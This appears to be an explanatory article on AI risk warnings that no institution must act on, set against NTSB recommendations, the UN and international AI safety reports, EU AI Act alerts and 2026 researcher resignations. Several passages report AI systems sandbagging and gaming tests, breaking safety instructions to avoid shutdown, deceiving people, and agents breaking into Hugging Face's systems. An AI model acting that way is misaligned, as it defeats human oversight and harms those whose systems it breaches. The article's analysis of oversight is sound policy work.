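# AI risk warnings that no institution is required to act on

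## What makes an institution responsible for acting on a warning

AI risk warnings are published or reported statements that advanced AI could cause serious harm, or that such harm is becoming more likely. The harms include large-scale cyberattacks, help with building biological weapons, and AI systems that escape human control. Most of the warnings concern models from frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI.

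The warnings take four forms. Governments commission scientific reports that summarize the evidence on risk. Researchers, including some current and former employees of the developers, speak out in open letters, interviews and resignation statements. Developers publish the risks that they and outside testers find in their models. Companies, users and journalists report incidents in which something has already gone wrong.

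A warning usually has an addressee, the person or body it is directed to, but the addressee may have no obligation to respond. The warning's owner is a body that a law or other binding rule requires to respond to that kind of warning. If no such body exists, the warning is unowned, even if many people read it and some act on it. Whether a warning has an owner does not depend on whether it is correct.

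### Five steps from warning to consequence

"Responding" to a warning can mean several things, and a rule may require one of them without the rest.

An institution receives a warning when it arrives through a channel the institution monitors, such as a formal letter or a reporting website. The institution assesses the warning when people with the relevant knowledge examine the evidence and judge how real and how large the danger is. It answers when it publicly states its conclusions and what it intends to do. It acts when it changes something that affects the danger, for instance by writing a rule, ordering a product off the market or changing its own practices. It is answerable for not acting if someone else, such as a court or legislature, can demand an explanation or impose a penalty.

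In practice, institutions often complete some of these steps without the others. An agency can receive thousands of reports and read few of them. It can assess a danger carefully and never tell anyone the result, or answer on time with a well-argued refusal. After a disaster, a legislature may act with hardly any assessment. So for any given warning, it helps to identify the step where the legal obligation stops.

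### Duties, powers and volunteers

Statutes usually create a duty with "must" or "shall" and a power with "may." An American court can order an agency to take a specific step that a statute commands. If the statute only permits the step, the agency normally decides whether and when to take it. Powers still matter, because a body without any can do little with a warning except pass it on. But an official who doesn't use a power breaks no rule and often doesn't have to explain why.

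A duty to report falls on the sender and is easy to mistake for a duty to respond, which falls on the recipient. For example, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025, known as SB 53, requires frontier developers to send certain incident reports to a state office. Under a reporting duty alone, the recipient could file a report unread without breaking the rule. A duty to respond can require the recipient to assess the report, answer it or act on it.

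Some institutions act on warnings even though no rule requires them to. A government institute may test a model after reading a worrying paper, or a company may delay a product. Voluntary action can be as useful as action the law requires, but it does not make an institution responsible for acting. The institution decides how much of the problem to take on, and if it stops when its budget or leadership changes, no one has grounds to object.

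### A duty to answer: the US transport safety board

American transport safety has had a written duty to answer safety recommendations for half a century. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) is an independent federal agency that investigates aviation, rail, road, marine and pipeline accidents and recommends changes to prevent more of them. Congress created it within the Department of Transportation in 1967 and separated it from the department with a 1974 act. The Board cannot order anyone to adopt its advice. *Responding to our Safety Recommendations*, the NTSB's guidance page for recipients, states that it "can only make recommendations".

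Under section 1135 of *Title 49* of the U.S. Code, the Secretary of Transportation must give a formal written response within 90 days to each recommendation received from the National Transportation Safety Board. The Secretary's department includes the federal safety regulators for airlines, railroads, cars, trucks and pipelines. The Secretary must either agree to adopt all or part of the recommendation and propose a timetable, or refuse and give detailed reasons. The Board must then publish the recommendation and the response in a free public database. Some financial authorities work under a comparable rule, known as "act or explain".

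Section 1135 is strong on the middle of the five steps and weak at the end. The Board sends its recommendations directly to the Secretary, so receipt is not in doubt. The section does not expressly require the Secretary to assess them, but the Secretary could hardly give detailed reasons for a refusal without some assessment. The Secretary must reply by a deadline, and the reply is public, but it may lawfully be a refusal to act.

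The law holds the Secretary accountable mostly through public reporting. The Secretary must tell Congress every year which recommendations on airline operations the department has refused or not yet finished adopting, and explain any missed deadlines. Congress repealed the requirement for a broader yearly status report in 2024. Under a neighboring provision, the Board's annual report must describe the observed response to each recommendation. Section 1135 sets no penalty for replying late, refusing a recommendation, or missing a timetable. In 2002 Congress separately told the Secretary and the pipeline regulators to "fully comply" with the section, which suggests that some replies had been late.

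Section 1135 applies only to the department. The Board also writes to manufacturers, railroads, unions and state governments, but the section doesn't require them to reply. The Board's guidance only asks them to respond within 90 days, or 30 if the matter is urgent.

#### How often recipients comply

The NTSB has issued more than 15,682 recommendations since 1967 and closed 82 percent of them in an "acceptable" status, according to its *FY2025 Performance and Accountability Report*. Another 1,143 were open on September 30, 2025.

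That 82 percent is the Board's grading of responses to its own advice, and it combines recipients who must reply with those who need not. The NTSB's *Annual Report to Congress 2025* allows the two groups to be separated for one year. The Board closed 113 recommendations as acceptable in 2025 and 12 as unacceptable. For the Transportation Department's agencies, which must reply, the figures were 27 and 6, or 82 percent acceptable. For all other recipients they were 86 and 6, or 93 percent. These figures give no sign that the duty to reply raises compliance. They are too limited to show that it makes recipients less cooperative, because one year is a small sample and the Board often asks regulators for new federal rules, which are harder to deliver than a revised maintenance manual. At the end of the year, the department's agencies also had 186 open recommendations on which the Board rated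 their response unacceptable.

(The NTSB's *Safety Recommendations* page gives lower totals for 2025, 67 acceptable and 9 unacceptable. A recommendation with several recipients can count once or several times, which may explain the gap.)

Regulators look worse in journalists' tallies. InvestigateTV's *Up in the Air*, a project with the Arnolt Center for Investigative Journalism at Indiana University, covered 1,396 recommendations made to the aviation regulator since 2000. Nearly a quarter had ended as unacceptable or been replaced by a new recommendation after a later crash. This category is loose, because a replaced recommendation was not necessarily refused. For the railroad regulator, the Trains.com article *Investigative report examines FRA inaction on safety recommendations* (2026) reported a journalism center's finding that the agency had acted on five of 81 recommendations.

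Institutions can act at very different speeds on recommendations from the same accident. In January 2025 an Army helicopter and an airliner collided near Washington, killing all 67 people aboard. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) issued urgent recommendations that March and says the Transportation Secretary acted on them immediately. It issued 50 more recommendations with its final report in early 2026. Six months later the NTSB complained that "we are no closer today" to closing many of the serious safety gaps, though it credited Congress with significant steps.

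### Positive train control

The longest-running test of the Board's influence concerns positive train control, a system that automatically brakes a train about to run a stop signal, exceed a speed limit or enter a closed section of track.

Federal regulators had been able to require equipment of this general kind for decades. In 1920, Congress authorized the Interstate Commerce Commission, which then regulated railroad safety, to mandate automatic stopping devices. The Commission used that power in 1922 and again in 1947, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Positive Train Control (PTC)*. The Federal Railroad Administration, which later took over safety regulation, reviewed the 1947 speed threshold for such devices in 1983 and left it unchanged.

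The Board's campaign began after two commuter trains collided in Darien, Connecticut, in 1969, killing four people. The following year, the Board recommended only that the regulator study whether it was feasible to require automatic control where passenger trains meet other trains. The regulator replied that a suitable system did not appear possible at the time because of its cost and the extensive installation required, and the Board closed the matter as "acceptable action". *PTC's 50th Anniversary*, by David Schanoes, a retired railroad operations manager, quotes this exchange to dispute the Board's later claim to have urged positive train control for fifty years. Schanoes has a point, and the episode also affects how to read the 82 percent figure, because a regulator can earn an acceptable grade by studying a problem and leaving it alone if the Board asked only for a study.

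Later requests went further. The Board put automatic train control on its first "Most Wanted" list of safety improvements in 1990. In 1996 a collision in Silver Spring, Maryland, killed 11 people, and in 1997 the Board asked the regulator to require positive train control on all track that commuter and intercity passenger trains use. The regulator replied in 1998, as the law had obliged it to do for more than twenty years, but it did not impose the requirement. It wrote that the technology was expensive, that passenger operators would gain little unless freight railroads invested too, and that the burden might lead to service cuts and push travelers onto less safe forms of transport.

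These were serious reasons. In 2004 the regulator told Congress that the costs still exceeded the direct safety benefits. The Congressional Research Service put the eventual cost at about $14 billion and noted that only 75 of the 7,695 people killed in rail-related accidents over ten years were passengers, while most of the others were trespassers or motorists at crossings. Anyone who must give reasons for inaction may have good ones, and section 1135 leaves the Secretary to weigh them.

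In 2005 the regulator issued a rule setting a performance standard for systems that railroads "may choose to install", as its administrator told a senator (Boardman, 2008, *Statement of Joseph H. Boardman*). The Board had recommended requiring positive train control on main lines, starting with high-risk passenger corridors (NTSB, *Implement Positive Train Control Systems*). Even so, in September 2008 the Board's public scorecard listed the regulator's response as "acceptable", though "progressing slowly" (NTSB, *Railroad Issue Areas*). Under the Board's definitions at the time, a planned action was enough for an open recommendation to earn an acceptable rating (NTSB, *status definitions*).

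On September 12, 2008, a commuter train in Chatsworth, California, hit a freight train, killing 25 people. Investigators believed that the engineer had missed a red signal while texting. Congress was already considering a rail safety bill, partly because of a 2005 collision that had released chlorine gas and killed nine people. The Chatsworth crash sped up the bill, which became law as the Rail Safety Improvement Act 34 days after the crash. It required railroads to install positive train control by the end of 2015 on most passenger routes and on busy freight routes carrying the most toxic cargo.

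Railroads told Congress that they could not meet that date either, and Congress moved the deadline to 2018, with up to two more years for railroads that qualified. On December 29, 2020, the Federal Railroad Administration (2020) announced that the system was running on all 57,536 required route miles. That was 22 years after the regulator's written reply and 12 years after the law. NTSB (2021) counted 154 accidents between 1969 and 2019 that the technology would have prevented, and the NTSB's *Testimony on Amtrak* (2019) put the deaths at almost 300. Schanoes objects to the count because the satellite positioning that modern systems use was not readily available to civilians until the 1990s.

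Some railroads had acted before they were required to. After the Darien collision, the railroad and its successor, Metro-North, installed centralized signaling and cab signals on that branch, although the Board had asked only for a study. But Metro-North's equipment elsewhere was designed to keep trains apart and did not enforce speed limits when no other train was near. In December 2013, one of its trains derailed in the Bronx after approaching a 30-mph curve at 82 mph, and four passengers died. The regulator ordered the railroad to add speed control only after this derailment.

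### The bodies that receive AI warnings

Six public bodies, or groups of them, are repeatedly involved in handling AI warnings. Some are regulators, which supervise companies under binding rules and can penalize violations. Despite these powers, a regulator is responsible for acting on a warning only if a rule requires it to respond.

The AI Office is the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose AI models under the EU AI Act. The Act allows the Commission to demand information from developers, evaluate their models and fine them. The US Federal Trade Commission is a regulator with a general remit over competition and consumer protection. It can take action against AI companies for unfair or deceptive practices, as it can against companies in most other industries.

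State attorneys general, the chief legal officers of the American states, are better described as enforcers than as regulators, because they investigate and sue but do not supervise AI companies day to day. California's attorney general can seek penalties under SB 53. The California Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) coordinates the state's response to disasters such as fires and earthquakes. It receives the incident reports that SB 53 requires, but it does not regulate AI.

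The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, tests models and develops ways to measure what they can do. The UK AI Security Institute, part of the British government's science and technology department, tests frontier models and publishes research on their risks. Neither is a regulator, and neither can order a developer to change or withdraw a model.

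## Scientific reports commissioned by governments

Governments set up some of the bodies that now warn them about AI. Two of them, an international team of scientists and a new United Nations panel, published major assessments in February and July 2026, respectively. No government has to respond to either. The European Union, however, gave a panel of experts a formal channel for alerting the AI Office, which must evaluate every alert.

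### The International AI Safety Report

Governments attending the first AI Safety Summit, which the British government hosted at Bletchley Park in November 2023, asked for a shared account of the science to inform their decisions. The second edition of that account, *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues, came out on February 3, 2026. Its chair, Yoshua Bengio, is a Canadian computer scientist who won the Turing Award, computing's best-known prize.

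More than 30 people wrote the report, which synthesizes existing research. Outside specialists commented on early drafts, and a fuller draft then went to senior researchers, AI companies, civil society groups and an Expert Advisory Panel nominated by governments and international organizations. In all, over 100 experts took part. The UK AI Security Institute and Mila, an AI research institute in Montreal, provided the secretariat.

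Governments can influence the report's text through their nominees but cannot veto it. The advisory panel gave only technical feedback, which the writing team was free to use or reject. According to its disclaimer, the report does not necessarily represent the views of its chair or of the governments that supported it. It makes no specific policy recommendations.

According to Bengio and colleagues, the report's advisory panel had nominees from 29 countries, the EU, the UN and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy countries. China nominated a member, but the United States did not, even though its government has the most direct authority over the leading developers and American companies train many of the most capable models. Several of those companies, including Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, reviewed the report, and researchers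 at American universities helped to write it.

Bengio and colleagues limited the second edition to "emerging risks", meaning those that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities, and dropped topics covered in the first, such as bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects. They narrowed the scope to complement the work of the new UN panel.

### The UN Panel and the Global Dialogue

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (the UN Panel) on August 26, 2025, with resolution 79/325. The Assembly appointed the panel's 40 members, who come from every region and serve in a personal capacity. Bengio co-chairs the panel with Maria Ressa, a journalist from the Philippines who won the Nobel Peace Prize.

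The UN Panel outlined its mandate in a September 2026 press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026*. The panel writes annual reports on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI, and shorter briefs on fast-moving issues. The reports must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" and cover only non-military AI. UN staff support the scientific work but do not direct it, and the UN does not review or approve the findings.

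The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) released a preliminary report on July 1, 2026. Its authors, who include scientists from the United States, China and Russia, present it as a "broad consensus" that no member has to endorse in full. The report went to the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a meeting of governments in Geneva on July 6 and 7. The next annual report is due in time for a second Dialogue in New York in May 2027, according to the UN Panel's *Preliminary Report* page.

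### What the scientists found

Both groups report that researchers have already observed some dangers and that nobody can rule out others.

Bengio and colleagues report that several companies released new models in 2025 with extra safeguards because testing could not rule out that the models would give novices meaningful help in developing biological weapons. The developers considered this possibility serious enough to spend effort on, and their tests were not good enough to dismiss it, but this does not establish that any novice could have built a weapon with a model's help.

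The evidence on cyberattacks is more direct. According to the same report, criminals and groups associated with states are already using AI tools in real operations. But this evidence comes from security analysis by AI companies, which can see how people use their own models and have some discretion over what they publish. Such analysis can show that misuse happens but is a poor guide to how often, because a company cannot count the attackers it fails to notice or those who use someone else's model.

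Bengio and colleagues write that models now more commonly distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests, so dangerous capabilities "could go undetected before deployment". The UN Panel similarly reported that AI systems increasingly mislead people in practice about what they know, plan or can do, and that a model able to recognize a test could deliberately perform worse on it. The recognition and deception have been observed, while undetected dangerous capabilities are a possibility inferred from them. The weakness of testing is arguably the most consequential finding in either report, because it casts doubt on reassuring test results as well as alarming ones.

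The UN Panel found that reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous AI systems are lacking. Its evidence included laboratory experiments in which AI systems violated safety instructions to avoid being shut down. Laboratory results may not carry over to other settings. In September the Panel added a case from outside the laboratory, in which AI agents under evaluation at OpenAI had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The Panel concluded that three conditions for losing control were all present in a real system: a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it, and an environment that allowed it.

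The brief was cautious about drawing conclusions from one incident. The Panel thought the immediate lesson was that people had overlooked basic cybersecurity. It was more concerned that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own and hide what they do. The Panel did not predict a severe loss of control, but it also declined to treat the uncertainty as a sign that AI systems will stay controllable.

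The broadest warning in the July report is that the gap between AI's abilities and the methods for managing its risks "may lead to catastrophic outcomes". Launching the report, Bengio said that science currently cannot guarantee that more capable AI will not cause catastrophic harm, as quoted in Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026). That statement gives no probability of disaster, so a reader who thinks the probability is tiny could accept it and still disagree about what to do.

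#### What a synthesis can show

A synthesis can show how much evidence exists, how good it is and where specialists from different countries agree, which is very useful to a minister without technical staff. It cannot supply evidence that nobody has collected or that companies have withheld. The UN Panel found that developers largely design their own safety evaluations, and that government experts mainly receive the test data developers choose to share. Assurance of safety therefore "largely depends on developer goodwill". Any report that summarizes the public evidence is also limited by what developers disclose.

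The two reports also share people and sources, so their agreement is weaker confirmation than agreement between two separate investigations would be. Bengio leads the international report and co-chairs the UN Panel, two other Panel members were senior advisers to the international report, and both groups draw on the same research literature. Their agreement does show that the conclusions withstood review by different groups.

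The reports also become outdated quickly. In February, Bengio and colleagues wrote that AI agents could reliably complete some coding tasks that take a human programmer about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year earlier. By July, the UN Panel was citing a study in which the length of certain software tasks that leading systems could complete doubled every four to seven months. At that rate, AI systems become noticeably more capable between one annual report and the next. The Panel's shorter briefs partly address this, and the one on Hugging Face appeared in the same season as the incident.

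### No government has to reply

Governments received the warnings. At the launch of the UN report, Secretary-General António Guterres told journalists that it was going to every government that morning, according to the UN transcript, *Press Conference with the Co-Chairs of the Independent Scientific Panel* (2026). The governments that nominated advisers to the *International AI Safety Report* saw its contents before publication, through the review of the draft.

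The next step, assessment, is optional, and the UN Panel reported that most countries, including many advanced economies, lack the technical expertise to assess the most capable models. A government without that expertise can read the Panel's summary of the evidence but has to take it largely on trust.

No rule requires governments to respond to these reports, either. Under the UN Charter, General Assembly resolutions are recommendations except on the UN's internal matters, so Resolution 79/325 could give the Panel its tasks but could not legally require states to respond to its findings. The Global Dialogue is a forum for discussion and has no authority to impose such a duty. Creating one would take a treaty, a Security Council decision or national laws. Countries at the Bletchley summit asked for evidence to inform decisions but did not commit to making any.

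Guterres urged governments not to wait. "We can no longer say we did not know," he said, adding, "What we do with it is now up to all of us." His words fairly describe a warning that is addressed to every government but that no institution is required to act on.

#### What governments did

Some governments have responded voluntarily, mostly in general terms. A British minister and an Indian minister each wrote a foreword to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. The British minister called it an essential tool for policymakers and reaffirmed support for international partnerships. The Indian minister discussed model testing and thresholds for dangerous capabilities, and wrote that the report should help countries shape national strategies. Neither minister used their foreword to announce a new measure in response to a finding.

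The Australian Government's web page *International AI safety report 2026*, last updated in June 2026, summarizes the report's findings and notes the uncertainty about how fast AI will progress. It also says that developers, researchers and policymakers need to adopt appropriate risk management practices, a conclusion the scientists left to their readers. The government thus uses the report as a reason for action, but the page sets no requirement or deadline and names no responsible agency.

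In September, Bengio told the UN Security Council that AI companies themselves admit to catastrophic risks, and he called for licensing of frontier AI (Stanciuc, 2026, *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk*). The Council can adopt decisions that bind UN members, but hearing a speaker does not oblige it to act. By early October, Finland and Norway were leading an initiative for an international body to monitor AI safety. Twenty other countries had signed it, and the EU backed it. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) summarizes the reporting on the initiative.

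It is hard to know how much the scientific reports contributed. When Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, argued for an international agreement that autumn, she pointed to the summer's incidents, in which AI agents had escaped their environments, inserted malicious code and deceived people. The reports may have made officials more willing to take those incidents seriously, but the incidents may equally have persuaded them with little help from the reports.

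According to Uuk's summary, the US government opposes international regulation because it says regulation would hinder innovation, and President Donald Trump has dismissed existential risk from AI as a "hoax". No rule requires the government to explain where it thinks the scientists' evidence is wrong, so outsiders cannot tell whether it rejects the findings or accepts some of them but dislikes the proposed remedies.

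### Why the scientists make no recommendations

The UN Panel's formula is to be relevant to policy without prescribing it, which closely follows the approach of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN body that assesses climate research. The main argument for this formula is that people who disagree about policy can still agree about evidence. For example, American, Chinese and Russian scientists can all sign a statement that models behave differently when they detect a test. But whether governments should license developers depends partly on how much one values economic growth, national security or independence from foreign technology, and scientists have no special authority on those questions.

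Restraint may also protect the authors' independence. Governments agreed that they would not approve the UN Panel's findings before publication. They would probably have been less willing to agree to this if the panel could publicly instruct them to ban a product or fund an inspectorate. The UN Panel also argues that its scientific character should make its findings "resilient to political cycles". A report tied to one government's preferred policy might lose its readers after the next election.

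According to Mila, the co-chairs described the report as a common baseline for all governments, including those of countries that do not develop AI. Without it, a small country may have to rely on the developers' own accounts.

Critics can reply that a finding without a recommendation is easy to ignore. Anyone could compare the NTSB's request for positive train control with the railroad regulator's written refusal. It is much harder to say what would count as refusing the finding that reliable control methods for AI are lacking. A government could fund a research program, convene a conference or do nothing, and in each case claim to have taken the science into account. Expert reports on pandemic preparedness before 2020 had a similar problem.

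Neutral reports have not won universal support either. The United States nominated no one to the international report's advisory panel, even though the report makes no recommendations. Neutrality is also difficult to maintain. The UN Panel's July report calls for "proactive investment" to make AI systems reflect more of the world's languages and cultures, which is close to a policy recommendation. Bengio's call for licensing went well beyond anything the two reports could contain. He is entitled to his opinion, and many people worked on the reports, but because he leads both assessments while campaigning for licensing, opponents of licensing have an easy reason to distrust the assessments.

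Much of this dispute confuses whether scientists should stay neutral with whether governments should have to respond. The arguments for neutrality are good reasons for scientists to avoid writing policy, but they give governments no reason to avoid replying. A national law could require a ministry to state, within a fixed period, which main findings it accepts and what it intends to do about them, without requiring the scientists to recommend anything. Climate science already has a limited version of this, because governments approve the summary of each climate report line by line, which makes it awkward for them to disown the evidence later. Neither AI report includes such a step. The main drawback of a duty to reply would be political, because governments that expect to answer for a report may try harder to control its contents.

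### The EU's qualified alert

The EU AI Act comes closest to making an institution responsible for handling expert warnings about AI. It provides for a scientific panel of independent experts to support its enforcement, and one of the panel's tasks is to warn the AI Office about dangerous models. The panel has 60 members, who serve renewable two-year terms and cannot work for AI providers.

Under Article 90 of the Act, the panel may send the AI Office a "qualified alert" when it has reason to suspect that a general-purpose AI model poses a "concrete identifiable risk" at EU level, or that a model meets the Act's conditions for classification as a model with systemic risk, which brings additional obligations for its developer. The Act presumes that a model has the capabilities needed for this classification if its training used more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. An alert must identify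 a contact at the developer, describe the facts and give reasons.

Under Article 90, the Commission "may exercise the powers" it has over developers once it receives an alert, so the Act itself creates no duty to act. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025), a more detailed set of rules, gives the AI Office some duties after the panel sends an alert. The panel can send one only if at least half its members plus one, or 31 of 60, vote for it.

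| Step | What the rules require after a qualified alert |
|---|---|
| Receive | The AI Office must provide a secure channel through which the panel can send alerts. |
| Assess | The AI Office must evaluate the alert and process it within two weeks of receiving it in complete form. If the Office asks for more information, the alert does not count as complete until that information arrives. |
| Answer | The AI Office must decide whether to launch any measures, and must close the alert if it decides against them. The rules do not expressly require it to give reasons for closing one. |
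| Act | The Commission may demand information from the developer, evaluate the model or request changes. It does not have to. |
| Answer for inaction | The AI Office must inform the AI Board, which represents the EU's member states, about measures it takes. The rules contain no matching requirement for alerts it closes. |

The AI Office must therefore assess this kind of warning quickly and reach a decision, but anything further is discretionary. It has no stated duty to tell the public, or even the panel, why it closed an alert. The American transport rule has almost the reverse gaps, since it requires public reasons for a refusal but does not expressly require an assessment.

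The omission stands out because the same regulation requires reasons elsewhere. If the panel asks for help getting information from a developer and the AI Office finds the request unnecessary or disproportionate, the Office must explain its refusal to the panel. It is also unclear whether alerts must be published. The Office must publish the panel's opinions and recommendations, subject to confidentiality, but the list of documents doesn't mention alerts. One could argue that an alert counts as an opinion because alerting is one of the panel's official tasks, but a cautious official could argue that it doesn't.

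The Act's drafters seem to have expected alerts to lead to action, since *Recital 163* describes alerts "which trigger follow-ups, such as investigations". But the operative article uses the word "may", and recitals help courts interpret EU law without creating obligations of their own.

#### A late start and no known alerts

*EU Commission counts on scientific advisers to bridge AI models' enforcement gap* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported in July 2025 that the Commission planned to rely on alerts to monitor models for a year. The AI Act's rules for general-purpose models were about to take effect, but the Commission would not gain its full investigative powers until August 2026.

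For most of that year, the duty to evaluate alerts was in force, but the panel, the only body able to issue them, did not yet exist. Applications closed in September 2025, and the Commission announced the members on June 1, 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026). The announcement came about two months before the twelve-month gap ended.

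According to the European Commission, the panel held a special meeting on October 9, 2026, to discuss incidents in which developers lost control of models, the difficulty of monitoring newer models, and AI systems that help to improve themselves. The Commission reported on November 25, in *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, that the panel also contributed questions to the AI Office's requests for information from OpenAI and Anthropic about those incidents. Neither account mentions a qualified alert, but the panel may have sent one, because the rules do not clearly require alerts to be published.

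If the panel has not issued an alert, that may be because it had little need to. An alert can get the Commission to look at something it has overlooked, but here the Commission was already asking questions, which the panel was helping to write. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) also noted legal uncertainty about whether the AI Act covers models that escape during testing. The alert mechanism has therefore not yet been tested in the most informative case, where the panel sees a danger that the AI Office would prefer to leave alone.

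Even with a well-used alert system, no institution would be responsible for acting on most of the findings in the international reports. An alert must concern a particular model and identify a contact at its developer, but the finding that safety tests are becoming less reliable applies to the whole industry. The panel could cite that finding as background in an alert about one model, or raise it in general advice to the AI Office. The duty to evaluate and decide within two weeks does not cover general advice.

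## Public statements and resignations by AI researchers

No one is required to act on a warning that AI researchers publish on their own in a letter, post or essay. By contrast, if 31 experts on the EU's scientific panel vote for a warning, the AI Office must evaluate it within two weeks.

### Open letters, 2023 to 2026

The current series of open letters began in March 2023, a few months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from powerful technologies, organized the pause letter that year and the 2025 statement on superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human abilities. The Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, published the one-sentence extinction statement. Several research and policy groups launched the call for "red lines", uses and behaviors of AI that they want governments to forbid everywhere.

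| Statement | Request | Signatories | Addressee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, March 2023 | Stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months | Over 30,000 people, including Yoshua Bengio and Elon Musk | All AI labs, with governments as a fallback |
| Extinction statement, May 2023 | Treat the risk of extinction from AI as a global priority | Hundreds of researchers and executives | None |
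| Red lines call, September 2025 | Reach an international agreement on red lines by the end of 2026 | Over 200 prominent people, including Nobel laureates | Governments |
| Superintelligence statement, October 2025 | Prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree it can be safe and the public strongly supports it | Eventually over 100,000 people | None |
| "Pacing the Frontier", July 2026 | Support an international effort to develop tools for slowing AI development | Over 1,200 employees of frontier AI companies | The US government |

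No frontier developer paused training in response to the first letter, and no government imposed a moratorium. The extinction statement contained no specific demands, which probably made it easier to sign. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all signed it while competing to build stronger models. The 2025 red lines call built on an earlier statement by scientists from the United States, China, Britain and elsewhere. According to an article on Portside, those scientists had proposed that national authorities agree on warning signs, such as an AI system copying itself. The 2025 call added a deadline, but no government is responsible for meeting it.

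People working at AI companies signed the July 2026 statement. They included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, according to Nolan (2026) in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. Willison (2026) counts 1,324 signatories. The signatories were particularly worried that AI systems that help design their successors could speed up progress until people no longer understood or controlled the results.

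The signatories did not ask anyone to slow down yet. In the text quoted in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, they wrote that each company and country faces "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone, and that the world lacks the tools to slow down together. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, told Nolan that many signatories wanted the option of a slowdown rather than an immediate pause. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, discussed such tools with the White House, according to Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026). The White House had no obligation to answer the statement itself.

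### Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on September 8, 2026, after three years working on model training there and at OpenAI. In a post on X, he wrote that AI's own developers sincerely think it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. He accused both companies of "gambling with our lives", according to City AM's *Anthropic researcher quits as colleague warns AI could ‘kill all humans’*. He said people at Anthropic understood the stakes but believed they had to get there first because no one else would act responsibly.

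Coxon called on other staff to rethink their work, as The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic worker quits over AI firms ‘gambling with our lives’* (2026) reported. Forlini (2026), a reporter at Fortune, objected that Coxon had not explained what the public should do about the danger. The complaint is fair because his post reached so many people outside the industry, though his colleagues could respond to his appeal immediately.

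Within days, the post had more than 100 million views. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that earlier resignations with similar messages had reached far fewer people. Jan Leike's announcement in May 2024 that he was leaving OpenAI drew 6.1 million views, and Mrinank Sharma's departure from Anthropic in February 2026 drew about 1 million. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and one of the field's founders, had left Google in 2023 to speak freely about risk.

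Lichtenberg attributes much of the difference to timing. By September, a majority of Americans opposed new data centers near them, so Coxon had a receptive audience. Lichtenberg also describes an "availability cascade", in which people find a claim more plausible because they keep hearing it. The size of Coxon's audience affected how many politicians responded, but it isn't evidence that he was right or wrong, because a cascade can spread a true warning as easily as a false one.

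#### What Hubinger said

Evan Hubinger leads Anthropic's work on alignment science, the study of how to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. He publicly agreed with Coxon that AI could kill all humans and added, "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade." Axios quoted him in *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026), and Fortune (2026) reported the same figure.

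*If AI is going to destroy humanity* (Pringle, 2026) later presented Hubinger's lower limit as an upper one, describing his estimate as a "low" chance with a maximum of 10 percent. The word "low" may have come from a separate remark, reported by City AM, in which Hubinger stressed that he considered the risk from *current* models low but was worried about superintelligence arising when AI systems help build more powerful successors.

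Hubinger also wrote that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to have one. That admission is arguably more useful than his percentage, because he did not show how he arrived at the number, but he leads the team that would be expected to know whether a plan exists. Two more Anthropic researchers, Samuel Marks and Joe Benton, supported Coxon's account, and Marks wrote that more senior employees were generally more concerned.

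### Amodei's essays

Amodei had already warned of civilization-level damage in January, in a 38-page essay covered by Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). The weekend after Coxon resigned, he called for slower progress in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). His first reason was that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build the next generation of AI. His second was that OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face's systems, behavior that he thought could be catastrophic in a more capable group of agents. He worried that within six to 12 months such a group could take over the entire internet with a persistent network of hijacked computers.

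His plan has three steps, and each depends on different people:

- Frontier developers give outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. Anthropic committed itself to this and asked governments to require it of its competitors.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Amodei wrote that some of this coordination is legally difficult and needs government support.
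- The United States and other democracies try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, while taking seriously the difficulty of checking compliance.

Anthropic controlled only the first step. Altman also agreed to give evaluators this kind of access, according to Carson's (2026) opinion piece *The people building the most powerful AI*. Carson is the president of an advocacy group that wants such access made mandatory.

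Amodei defended the timing of his proposal by criticizing the pause letter. He thought a slowdown "made little sense" in 2023 because models could not yet act coherently in the world or deceive people in significant ways, so researchers would have had little to study. Supporters of the pause could answer that countries also needed time to write laws and build institutions, and did not need better models to do so. Amodei himself now argues that more time would help public deliberation.

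In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on November 30, Amodei (2026) proposed legislation with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own development, and a slower pace at the frontier. He also announced that Anthropic had delayed its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks, to January. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (2026) that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days.

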